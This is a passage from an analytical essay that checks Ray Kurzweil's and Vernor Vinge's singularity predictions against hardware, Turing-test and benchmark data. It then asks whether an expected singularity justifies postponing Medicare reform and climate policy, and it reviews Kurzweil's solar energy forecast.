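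Stuart Armstrong, who had tested the Maes-Garreau law with Sotala, organised an independent check. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he asked volunteers to rate 172 statements from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. He recruited them on the forum LessWrong and on a Reddit page about the future. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. His companion post on the method, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, explains that each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, so that people who stopped early did not all cover the same part of the list. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, rated the predictions separately.

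In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. This time 34 volunteers took part, and they made 3,078 ratings. The percentages for 2019 in the table come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| Year predicted | Who judged | Statements | True or nearly true | Partly true or undecided | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
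| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil called a prediction essentially correct if it was only a few years from coming true, reasoning that the book dated its predictions by decade. This leniency explains little of the gap between his score and the volunteers'. Without the 12 predictions he rated this way, he would still have scored 78 per cent, nearly twice the volunteers' figure.

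Most of the difference probably comes from how Kurzweil interpreted his own predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and counted cameras and music players as portable computers. One reader of Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil used "common" for anything on sale, whatever its price. Another suggested the volunteers might have the facts wrong, since many people have not heard of the latest products. That would be Kurzweil's best objection, but nobody tested it.

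The score also depends on how assessors divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so a failed forecast earned half marks. Dividing the text can also lower his score, because several statements may depend on one that turns out false. A reader who gave credit only when every part of a prediction was right put the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent.

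None of these scores accounts for how hard the predictions were. Armstrong considered even 30 per cent much better than chance, but he could not calculate what chance would give without forecasts that other people made in 1999 about the same things. One reader remembered marking which predictions seemed right in a copy of the book at school, and those marks could have served as a first comparison.

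The predictions for 2019 did much worse, and the volunteers rated more than half of them plainly false. They agreed completely on only five statements, rating them all false. All five described virtual reality so convincing that, for instance, people would mistake a caller for someone in the room. The highest-rated statement was that a human underclass would still exist. Kurzweil generally did better on software than on hardware. By 2019, speech recognition and machine translation were useful and neural networks were widely used, but carbon-nanotube chips were still far from commercial sale.

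Some readers suggested that Kurzweil's predictions were right but about ten years early. Armstrong doubted that one correction would fit them all. The predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place at a distance had apparently failed, then seemed to come true in 2020, but because of a pandemic, not accelerating returns.

Armstrong's volunteers judged 42 per cent of Kurzweil's ten-year forecasts correct, but only 24 per cent of his twenty-year forecasts. That record is too weak to justify trusting a thirty-year forecast, such as his date of 2029, on his authority alone.

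### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil wrote in his 2010 review that the price-performance of computing had followed a "perfectly smooth" double exponential for 110 years. His chart ended in 2008, and growth since then has been much slower than his formula requires.

In 1999 Kurzweil expected that a personal computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2019. The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compared this with an Apple iMac Pro, which performed 1.1 × 10¹³ and cost more than $10,000 in its fastest version. The post puts the shortfall at about 1,000 times, though its figures give nearly 2,000. The iMac is a poor choice because much of its price pays for things other than computing speed. A $700 graphics card was about as fast, so $6,000 worth of these cards would have fallen short by a factor of about 200.

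Graphics cards are a fairer test, since they offer a lot of calculation per dollar and researchers train neural networks on closely related chips. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX cost $599 at its release in November 2006 and performed about 346 billion operations a second. Nvidia's RTX 5080 cost $999 in January 2025 and performed about 56 trillion. Neural networks can also run on much less precise numbers, and Nvidia claims the newer card can perform 1.8 quadrillion of these simpler operations a second under favourable conditions.

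| Calculations per second for $1,000 | End of 2006 | Start of 2025 | Increase | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 300,000 times | 1 year |
| Nvidia cards, standard precision | 5.8 × 10¹¹ | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 100 times | 2.75 years |
| Nvidia cards, lowest precision available | 5.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 3,100 times | 1.6 years |

Real hardware was ahead of the formula at the end of 2006, but by 2025 it was behind by a factor of about 900 at standard precision, or 28 at the lowest precision. The table slightly favors the hardware, because a working computer costs more than its graphics card. Allowing for inflation shortens the doubling time at standard precision to about two and a half years, which is still far longer than one year.

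According to the formula, $1,000 should have bought 10¹⁶ cps, Kurzweil's 2005 figure for a brain, by about 2023. The 2025 card reached 1/180 of this at standard precision, and at the measured pace the gap will not close until about 2045. At the lowest precision the card reached more than a sixth, and the gap should close in years rather than decades. Moravec's forecast has held up much better. The same card reached a little over half of his figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second at standard precision and 18 times his figure at the lowest. He was closer mainly because his estimate of the computing power a brain needs was a hundredth of Kurzweil's.

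The slower growth is a bigger problem for the 2045 forecast, in which $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ cps. Reaching that level would take until about 2137 at the standard-precision pace and about 2081 at the faster one. Even 2081 is optimistic, because engineers gained part of the faster growth by shortening numbers from 32 bits to 4, and they have few bits left to remove. Intelligent machines might speed up hardware design, but then the argument for 2045 would no longer rest on the historical trend.

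### The Turing test and the Long Bet

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 games in which a judge spent five minutes exchanging text messages with a person and a program at the same time, then had to say which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of its games.

It did this well only when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without this persona, it passed for the human in 36 per cent of games. Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can seem human but may be less able to work out what that requires.

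In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) removed the time limit, and their judges identified the program in 36 of 37 games. The researchers also ran the party game that gave Turing the idea for his test, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and judges were right in only 16 of 37 games. The researchers interpret Turing to mean that a machine passes if judges do no better against it than in the party game. By that standard, the program failed badly.

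| Test | Program | Time for each game | How often judges identified the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 without a persona | 5 minutes | 64% |
| Jones and Bergen's replication | GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit | 97% |

The last program may have failed for reasons other than the lack of a time limit. GPT-4-Turbo was an old model by the time the researchers revised their paper in August 2026. They had also told it to answer formally and in no more than two sentences, which is nearly the opposite of the persona that had worked for GPT-4.5. Judges who took longer were no more accurate than the others, but the average game lasted 14 minutes, so this result is a poor guide to what would happen in two hours.

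*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) described a test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The program met the standard set in advance. But with so few games, judges who could spot the program 60 per cent of the time on average might easily have got the same result.

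The Long Bet between Kurzweil and Kapor is considerably harder, because each interview lasts two hours and the committee could pick judges who know how these programs tend to fail. Temtsin and colleagues deliberately excluded computer scientists and philosophers. As a rough estimate, if the computer fooled each judge 59 per cent of the time, as GPT-5 did in the 15-minute games, it would convince at least two of the three judges in about 63 per cent of trials. It would also have to rank at least as high as two of the three human foils, and two hours of expert questions might well lower the 59 per cent success rate.

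Nobody appears to have held an official session by late 2026. Under the rules Kurzweil published in 2002, he or any other committee member can call one early if they find the money. The Long Now Foundation does not have to run more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. Kurzweil would have to pay for an early session, but he would not lose the bet if it failed, so he can try before the deadline.

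Forecasters mostly expected Kurzweil to win his bet with Kapor. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question about the bet on the forecasting site Metaculus, stood at 85 per cent in October 2025. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, stood at 60 per cent in July 2025. Both figures are old for this field and predate GPT-5's 15-minute results and the Finnish test.

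A win would show less than Kurzweil expected when he made the bet. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a program is, since GPT-4.5 did well partly by making human mistakes. Programs already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, and have to answer them more slowly and less accurately to pass. A machine could therefore pass in 2029 and still be unable to do much of the work people do, or fail because its answers were too good to seem human.

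### Tasks, puzzles and research

Tests of useful work bear more directly on whether machines have reached human level. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the figure at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May, METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

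Whether this reaches human level by 2029 depends heavily on the growth rate. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach about 19 working years by the end of 2029 if it doubled every four months, or about eight working months if it doubled every seven.

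METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable because its test includes too few long tasks. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The tasks mostly involve software, and the measure requires success only half the time, well below what an employer would accept from a person. The measure is good evidence of rapid progress on self-contained computer work, but even a horizon of several years would not show that a machine could run a school or settle a strike.

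The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a program can find out how unfamiliar interactive puzzles work and solve them. People can solve all of the puzzles. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent on another harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

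The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models. The higher figure also matters, because a customer can use the model and its supporting software together. It shows that much of the remaining weakness lay in how the system kept track of a long task, which engineers could fix without a more intelligent model. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had general intelligence, and superhuman intelligence would require much more than solving puzzles that every person can solve.

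Good's intelligence explosion depends on whether machines can do the research that improves them, and the best figures come from AI companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. People still choose what it works on, and they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

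An outside check by Kirgis and colleagues, published in July 2026 as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, was less encouraging. They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that machines were better at carrying out research than at judging whether the conclusions were sound, and an intelligence explosion would need both abilities.

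By late 2026, machines had therefore not met Vinge's 2007 standard of creatures who surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", but nobody could rule out that they would by 2030. If they do, it will hardly be the hard takeoff he defined in 2005, which has no obvious precursors, because few technologies have had more visible ones.

### What forecasters now expect

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Metaculus's median forecasts in July were much earlier, at August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first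 general AI system.

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for a machine that does better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is close to Vinge's idea of a superhuman mind, so the forecast implies that he will probably be wrong about 2030. A weakly general system has to pass a short list of tests, which is more like Kurzweil's bet. The institute also warned that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress, so 2050 may be too late.

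In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, disputed that Astra was artificial general intelligence. In October, Quiggin (2026) wrote in *The Singularity has been postponed* that superhuman AI was, like fusion power, "20 years away", and republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil. The comparison with fusion does not fit Kurzweil, whose 2029 date is now three years away.

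By November, others were giving much earlier dates. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was already speeding up research and might set off a runaway loop. Bauschard (2026) argued in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that the singularity had begun. He pointed to a single week in which an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and two AI companies posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation.

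Mathematicians need time to check such proofs, and Bauschard urged care with some of the claims. If the proofs hold, machines will have helped with work at the top of one intellectual field, but that would not show that they surpass people in every field. The Riemann claim is also hard to judge against Vinge's human-computer route, because it is unclear whether a mathematician working with a machine counts as a superhuman mind.

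### Can a date be right for the wrong reason?

If a machine passes the Long Bet test in 2029, Kurzweil would be right about the date, but his main argument for it, which relied on reverse-engineering the brain, would have failed. Developers built the systems of 2026 by training large neural networks on text and other data, not by copying the brain region by region. The general idea of a neural network had come from biology decades earlier.

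Kurzweil deserves some credit for his second route, neural nets that learn by reading, because it is close to what happened. But he gave no date for it, so it can't explain why he chose 2029.

Vinge was more accurate on this point than on his dates. In 2003, the trends he told readers to watch included machines that people would teach instead of programming in detail, and he did not rely on brain scans. His semi-whimsical law that software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware was also roughly right. Language models have tended to improve by fairly steady amounts each time developers multiply the computing power used to train them. But Vinge did not foresee how fast companies would increase that computing power.

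Forecasters who argued from computing power, including Moravec in 1998, were right that researchers needed far more of it. Neural networks were an old idea in 2000, but they became impressive only when people could train very large ones.

The argument worked much less well for predicting dates. Moravec and Kurzweil looked for the year when a $1,000 computer would match a brain, because they imagined one machine doing the work of one person. Instead, companies train a single model for far more than the $20 million that Moravec had ruled out, then sell its services to millions of people, so the price of a personal computer hardly matters. Much of the extra computing came from larger budgets. These grew faster than Kurzweil had expected, and computing per dollar grew more slowly. If 2029 turns out to be right, these two errors will have partly cancelled out.

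Luck is another possible explanation. Armstrong and Sotala found 95 dated predictions of human-level machines, and with so many dates spread over the century, at least one was likely to be close. People will remember that prediction and forget the others. This explanation applies less to Kurzweil than to most, because he was already the best known forecaster in 2005 and he bet on his date when most researchers thought it far too early. If he wins, he will deserve credit for his judgement, even if his derivation was poor.

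Even if AI reaches human level by 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, that would be weak evidence for his prediction of a Singularity in 2045. AI would have reached that level through a kind of software he treated as secondary and through spending that can't keep multiplying for another sixteen years, which gives little reason to trust his method again. His calculation for 2045 depends on how much computing a dollar buys, the part of his forecast that has gone most wrong.

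## Whether a near singularity makes debt and climate policy less urgent

A government that expects machines to make everybody rich soon may be tempted to put off dealing with its most expensive problems. In the 2000s, writers discussed this possibility mainly for American pensions and health care, and for climate change. Waiting would be justified only if the forecast date were correct and the new wealth or technology arrived before most of the damage, in a form that governments could use.

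### The race between technology and Medicare

In 2003 the economist Arnold Kling wrote "The Great Race", an essay on whether the American economy could outgrow the cost of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people over 65. He quoted from it on the economics website Econlib (2003), alongside congressional testimony by William Gale of the Brookings Institution. Gale said total federal spending since the war had normally been 18 or 19 per cent of national output. He expected Medicare, Social Security (the public pension) and Medicaid (health care for people on low incomes) eventually to cost more than 19 per cent alone, so taxes would have to rise. Kling thought a rise of that size could be catastrophic.

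He used Moore's law as shorthand for technological progress in general and imagined four futures, which he set out again in a 2010 Econlib post.

| | Congress reforms Medicare | Congress leaves Medicare as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Technology advances rapidly | Capitalist Utopia | Affordable Welfare State |
| Technology disappoints | Low Gear | Economic Implosion |

In Economic Implosion, taxes on workers rise above the level of any viable economy in history. Productive people move abroad or work in the black market, so the government raises taxes on those who remain, and more of them leave. In the Affordable Welfare State, the economy grows fast enough to pay for the promises made to the elderly, but nearly all the gains go to them. In Capitalist Utopia, there is enough wealth for other spending to grow too. In Low Gear, the economy grows slowly, but the country can afford its commitments.

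Kling preferred reform whether technology succeeded or failed, so no forecast would have changed his preference. Technological success would only make failing to reform less harmful. The forecast matters more to people who value generous public health care. They would choose the Affordable Welfare State if they were confident about technology, and would accept cuts only to avoid an implosion.

In another Econlib post that October (2003), Kling wrote that the safest course was still to reform both Medicare and Social Security in case the technology optimists were wrong. He added that if politicians failed to do so, the country might be lucky enough to be rescued by science.

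### Sevenfold growth by 2025

Kling (2005), in *Kurzweilomics*, turned Kurzweil's book into an economic forecast. Kurzweil had claimed that the rate of technological innovation doubles every decade. Kling inferred that the growth rate of productivity, or output per worker, would double every decade too. He started from 3.5 per cent a year for the decade ending in 2005, which gave 7 per cent for the next decade and 14 per cent for the one after that:

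1.07¹⁰ × 1.14¹⁰ ≈ 1.97 × 3.71 ≈ 7.3

An average income of $35,000 in 2005 would therefore grow to about $255,000 by 2025, after inflation. Kling also mentioned Hanson's model, which allowed for even faster growth.

He set a lower threshold for the economy to win the race with Medicare. If output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level, he argued, the foreign debt, the cost of Social Security and Medicare, and even gloomy forecasts of global warming would all become trivial. He did not calculate the figure of five from the cost of any of these. The table shows what different growth rates would produce over twenty years.

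| Annual growth, 2005 to 2025 | Output in 2025 compared with 2005 |
|---|---|
| 1.6% (the Social Security trustees' assumption) | 1.4 times |
| 2% (a typical economist's forecast) | 1.5 times |
| 3.5% (Kling's figure for the decade to 2005) | 2 times |
| 8.4% | 5 times |
| 7%, then 14% | 7.3 times |

The result depends heavily on the starting rate, which Kling took from an unusually good decade. If he had started from 1.6 per cent, the average for 1960 to 1992, growth would have doubled to 3.2 per cent and then 6.4 per cent. Output would have risen about two and a half times by 2025, half of what he needed. His rule also fits the past badly. Applied backwards from 3.5 per cent, it gives growth of 0.9 per cent a year in the decade to 1985 and 0.4 per cent in the decade before, well below the average for the period.

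Kling did not fully trust the forecast either. He compared a country that outgrew its debt to someone who wins a million-dollar lottery and pays off a car loan. He hoped for that outcome, but wrote that he was "still not comfortable" watching the government take on more obligations at the current rate. He did think, though, that recent productivity figures were reasonably consistent with the economy outgrowing the debt.

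Bradford DeLong, the economic historian whose output estimates Hanson had used, made a more modest argument in a column for Project Syndicate, one that did not require superhuman machines. When productivity had stagnated for almost two decades, he wrote, it made sense to say that the government had promised too much. Growth had since recovered, and he expected large advances in biotechnology and perhaps nanotechnology. His argument depended on the recovery lasting.

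### What happened to output per person

In January 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, returned to Kling's threshold in *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, which puts output per person at about $44,000 in 2005, in 2009 dollars, and about $70,000 now. The current figure is 1.6 times the 2005 figure, far below Kling's threshold of five times, and even 1.6 is probably too high.

The two figures do not seem to use the same prices. Cochrane's *Economic Growth* (2016) put output per person at just over $50,000 in 2009 dollars. To reach $70,000 in the same dollars by 2025, it would have had to grow by nearly 4 per cent a year. But FAI finds that between 2002 and 2024 the whole economy grew by more than 3.5 per cent only in 2004 and in 2021, when it was recovering from the pandemic. In 2017 dollars, output per person rose from roughly $54,000 in 2005 to roughly $70,000 in 2025, a factor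 of about 1.3. Kling's threshold would have required about $270,000.

He had also said that if Kurzweil was right, the debt would look like a molehill by 2040, a date that has not yet arrived. Output per person would have to grow by more than 9 per cent a year from 2025 to reach five times its 2005 level by then.

Kling's table assumed that better computers would bring much faster economic growth, and this assumption, rather than Moore's law, turned out to be the weak point. In April 2010 he wrote on Econlib that computers had kept getting smaller and cheaper, but technological progress in general had been disappointing, and the Singularity was "definitely behind schedule". The table also omits what happened next. Growth stayed ordinary and Congress did not make the cuts Kling wanted, but the economy has not imploded.

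By 2010 Kling was more worried about politics than technology. He feared a "Looting Scenario" in which pensioners, public employees and others compete to take as much as they can from the government. Higher taxes on savings would then leave less money for investment, and he found it hard to see how rapid innovation could continue. If he was right, the rows and columns of his table are not independent, because a government that postpones reform while it waits for new technology may delay that technology.

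Some people still expect rapid economic growth to come to the rescue. An FAI post quotes Elon Musk's forecast of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years. To see what would count as evidence of such growth, the post fits a simple statistical model to quarterly growth since the end of 2020. A single quarter of 10 per cent annualised growth would fall outside the model's 99 per cent prediction range, but a quarter of 5 per cent would not. The range is rough because the model uses only about five years of data. The post also acknowledges that a 10 per cent quarter could be a recovery from a war or an epidemic.

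### Gains that a government cannot tax

Kurzweil acknowledged in his 2024 book that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. He argued that this was mainly because official statistics leave out much of the value of information technology. In 1963 MIT paid $3.1 million for the computer he used as a student, and the full price counted toward national output. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars.

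He also tried to measure the value of free services by the time people spend on them. He estimated that about 186 million American adults used social media in 2020 and spent an average of 35 minutes a day on Facebook. Valued at the minimum wage, that time was worth about $287 billion a year. He estimated that all social media was worth over $1 trillion to users in 2019, compared with $36.1 billion of advertising revenue in the official figures.

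These estimates are probably too high. Kurzweil reasoned that someone who turns down $20 to mow a neighbour's lawn and spends the time on TikTok must get at least $20 of value from TikTok. But that person may just dislike mowing lawns. They might also have spent much of the time watching television otherwise, in which case only the extra enjoyment counts as a gain. FAI doubts that academic economists take the method seriously, though free services do have value.

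Even if Kurzweil's numbers were right, they would not help the budget, because governments mainly tax wages, profits and purchases, and a gain that involves no payment brings in no revenue. Thousands of dollars' worth of free entertainment does not pay for an American's surgery. FAI therefore argues that anyone who expects AI to pay for Medicare has to show both that the technology will arrive and that it will raise conventionally measured productivity.

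The post suggests one way around the problem. If companies could estimate what each customer was willing to pay, they could charge for services that are now free or cheap, and the payments would count as taxable output. Customers would then lose much of the benefit that Kurzweil described. Better entertainment could also reduce tax revenue. The post cites a 2021 paper by Aguiar and colleagues, who found that better video games had led young men to work less.

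Faster growth would also raise some of the government's costs. A reader of Kling's October 2003 Econlib post, signing as Andrew, pointed out that Social Security bases a new pension on the retiree's past wages, so higher wages lead to higher pensions after a delay. He put the programme's 75-year deficit at 1.9 per cent of the wages it taxes. If wage growth doubled from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent a year, the deficit would shrink only to about 0.8 per cent. Wage growth would have to more than triple to remove the deficit permanently.

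This is a good objection to relying on a moderate boom, but it is weaker if growth reaches 7 or 14 per cent. After people retire, their pensions rise with prices, not wages, so at those growth rates old pensions would soon be small compared with the wages that pay for them. A debt fixed in dollars would shrink even faster relative to output. If a government owed 60 per cent of a year's output and borrowed nothing more, sevenfold growth would reduce the debt to less than 9 per cent of output.

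Politicians could also spend the gains. Econlib (2005) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who wondered whether nanotechnology or a similar advance would massively expand the welfare state, as oil had in the Gulf. Another of Kling's readers noted that a cure for ageing would ruin Social Security unless the retirement age rose too. He estimated that American lifespans had grown by 10 to 15 years since the programme began, while the retirement age was rising by only two. Kurzweil forecast both great wealth and very long lives, so a government that budgeted for either should have budgeted for both.

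### Kurzweil's solar forecast

Kurzweil made a separate forecast about energy that did not depend on superhuman machines. In February 2008 he was on a panel of the US National Academy of Engineering and worked on its solar proposals with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. According to Live Science's *Solar Power to Rule in 20 Years, Futurists Say*, he said solar energy use was doubling every two years and would therefore grow a thousandfold in twenty years and meet all the world's energy needs.

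Solar had to start at about 0.1 per cent of the world's energy to reach 100 per cent after ten doublings. Kurzweil said that solar and wind together supplied about 1 per cent. Growing from 1 per cent to 100 per cent takes only six or seven doublings, or about thirteen years. He repeated the forecast in an interview with the journalist Lauren Feeney in 2011, and Solar Power World (2016) reported a third version. The table compares the three versions.

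| Year | Share of world energy Kurzweil gave | Doublings still needed | Date of 100 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | About 1%, including wind | Ten | 2028 |
| 2011 | 0.5% | Eight, plus "a couple" for growing demand | 2031 |
| 2016 | 2% | Six | 2028 |

All these starting shares seem much too high. PV Tech's *Could Kurzweil be right about solar, the Google of energy?* gives the world's solar capacity in 2008 as about 16 gigawatts, while the world used energy at an average rate of about 16,000 gigawatts. Panels running at full power day and night would have supplied 0.1 per cent of that, but darkness and cloud cut their average output to about a seventh, so the real share was nearer 0.014 per cent. Reaching 100 per cent from there requires almost thirteen doublings, which would take until about 2034 even if demand did not grow.

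Kurzweil's estimate of how fast solar power would grow was much more accurate than his starting point. By the end of 2024 the world had roughly 1,900 gigawatts of solar panels, nearly 120 times as much as in 2008, so capacity had doubled about every 2.3 years. In March 2008, Kling wrote on Econlib that the world would be very lucky if solar power doubled every two years on average for twenty years. He reasoned that growth would stop if nobody found a cheap, large-scale method and speed up if somebody did. He also wrongly expected that wind power would never become economical.

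The growth has slowed, however. Capacity doubled roughly every eighteen months until about the end of 2012, when it reached PV Tech's later figure of 104 gigawatts. Since then each doubling has taken almost three years. Growth will probably slow further as solar expands, because it will need more land, grid connections and ways to store power overnight.

Solar supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 but a little over 1 per cent of all its energy, because most energy is still used as fuel for transport, heating and industry. The share of all energy rises to about 3 per cent if solar is credited with the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. If solar's share had really been 2 per cent in 2016 and had doubled every two years, it would have reached 32 per cent by 2024.

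Kurzweil was also right that solar power would become cheap, though he expected it too soon. In 2008 he thought it might compete with fossil fuels within five years. Fortune (2020) quoted an assessment that solar had become cheaper than new coal or gas power in most countries, and credited him with predicting this when hardly anyone believed him.

He expected this because he saw solar as an information technology, and therefore subject to the law of accelerating returns. One of Kling's readers disagreed in 2008, writing that computers help engineers design better computers, but solar panels do not help anyone make better panels. The steady fall in solar prices does not show who was right, since other products also get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience and build bigger factories. Falling prices also do not guarantee that the number of panels will keep doubling at a fixed interval, because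 that depends on how many people buy them.

### Would the help come in time?

When Feeney mentioned climate scientists who thought the world had about ten years to change course, Kurzweil said, "I think we have plenty of time." He expected most energy to come from renewable sources within 15 or 20 years. Fifteen years later, fossil fuels still supply most energy.

Even if the 2008 forecast had come true exactly, other climate policies would still have been needed. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, so the damage depends on all the fuel people burn before the transition is complete, and with exponential growth, most of the transition happens near the end.

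| Year | Share of world energy if solar doubled every two years and reached 100% in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.1% |
| 2018 | 3% |
| 2022 | 12.5% |
| 2024 | 25% |
| 2026 | 50% |
| 2028 | 100% |

If total energy use stayed constant, solar would supply less than three years' worth of energy over the twenty years. Other sources, mostly fossil fuels, would supply the rest. In 2008, governments that wanted to limit warming would still have had good reason to save energy, build other clean power stations and try to speed up solar's growth.

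In *No time for the singularity*, the Canadian science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder argued that the Singularity would come too late to solve the climate problem. He assumed for the sake of argument that computers would exceed human intelligence within about 25 years and soon become godlike. But he thought people had to solve the problem within the next decade, and that "no amount of godlike thinking can reverse the irreversible". Boing Boing's *Karl Schroeder* linked to the essay in June 2008, so his deadline for solving the climate problem was 2018, and the machines were due by about 2033.

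Schroeder's argument is strongest for losses that nobody can undo, such as extinctions, and weaker for warming itself. Removing carbon dioxide from the air takes a lot of energy but does not violate thermodynamics, so very capable machines might still help in 2033. In *Climate is no game, and it is never over*, Koomey quotes a writer who argues that there is no single moment when it becomes too late, because three degrees of warming is worse than two, and four is worse than three. On this view, a late rescue would still be worth having, but every year of waiting would add to the harm.

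A version of Schroeder's essay on the environmental site Worldchanging, also called *No Time for the Singularity*, adds that people already had the social stability, resources and technology to act, and lacked only the will. They would still need all of these in 25 years, when they might have less of them. This suggests that climate change could delay the technology that is supposed to deal with it, much as Kling feared bad fiscal policy could.

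James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, argued that belief in an inevitable transformation makes people passive. Kurzweil's interview with Feeney shows why this might happen. When she asked about political gridlock and public apathy, he answered that exponential growth had continued through two world wars and the Great Depression, and that people would switch to solar because it was cheap. "It won't be a political issue," he said. But he had just told her that solar still needed subsidies or special circumstances in most situations. If governments had taken his forecast as a reason to end the subsidies, fewer people would have bought panels, making the forecast less likely to come true.

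Belief in rapid progress does not always make these problems seem less urgent. Kling took Kurzweil seriously and still wanted Medicare reform. Vinge used his 2007 talk to plan for a future without a Singularity. Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that the possibility of superintelligent machines did not remove the need to deal with climate change and poverty. Hughes identified a real temptation, but nobody has measured how many people give in to it.

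### How probable must a rescue be?

A simple example shows how confident a government would have to be before it waited. Suppose it can prevent a problem now for $10 billion. If it does nothing, the problem will cost $100 billion, unless a new technology arrives first and removes it at no cost. Let *p* be the probability of such a rescue. Waiting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $100 billion, which is less than $10 billion only if *p* is greater than 90 per cent. More generally, if *C* is the cost of acting now and *L* is the loss without action or rescue, waiting is cheaper when

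*p* > 1 − *C*/*L*

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the amounts are invented, in billions of dollars.

| Situation | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting if rescue comes | Cost of waiting if it does not | Waiting is cheaper if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 10 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| Rescue comes after some damage | 10 | 5 | 100 | 95% |
| Rescue comes after more damage | 10 | 10 | 100 | No probability is high enough |
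| Acting now is very expensive | 60 | 0 | 100 | 40% |
| The government can still act later, for 25 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 60% |
| The government can recover 8 of the 10 if rescue comes | 10, or 2 after a rescue | 0 | 100 | 98% |

The case for waiting is strongest when action is very expensive, or when the government can delay it without paying much more. In the second case, officials must also find out in time if a singularity is not going to solve the problem. That would be difficult with a hard takeoff, which by Vinge's 2005 definition gives no obvious warning.

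The chance that superhuman machines will solve the problem is also lower than the chance that they will arrive. To rescue the American budget, they would have to arrive in time and raise measured output, and the government would have to tax the gains and not commit the revenue to new promises. If each of these four steps has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of a rescue is only 41 per cent. That justifies waiting in only one row of the table, where acting now costs 60.

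### Reversible and irreversible choices

In February 2007 Kling answered a charge of inconsistency in a post on Econlib. Critics had noticed that some people who thought 75-year climate forecasts were too uncertain to act on were using equally distant forecasts to demand cuts in Social Security. He replied that the two policies have different costs if the forecast is wrong. Congress can reduce promised pensions now and restore them later if productivity grows strongly, so he put the cost of acting at essentially zero. Money spent on large cuts in carbon emissions cannot be recovered if the danger never appears.

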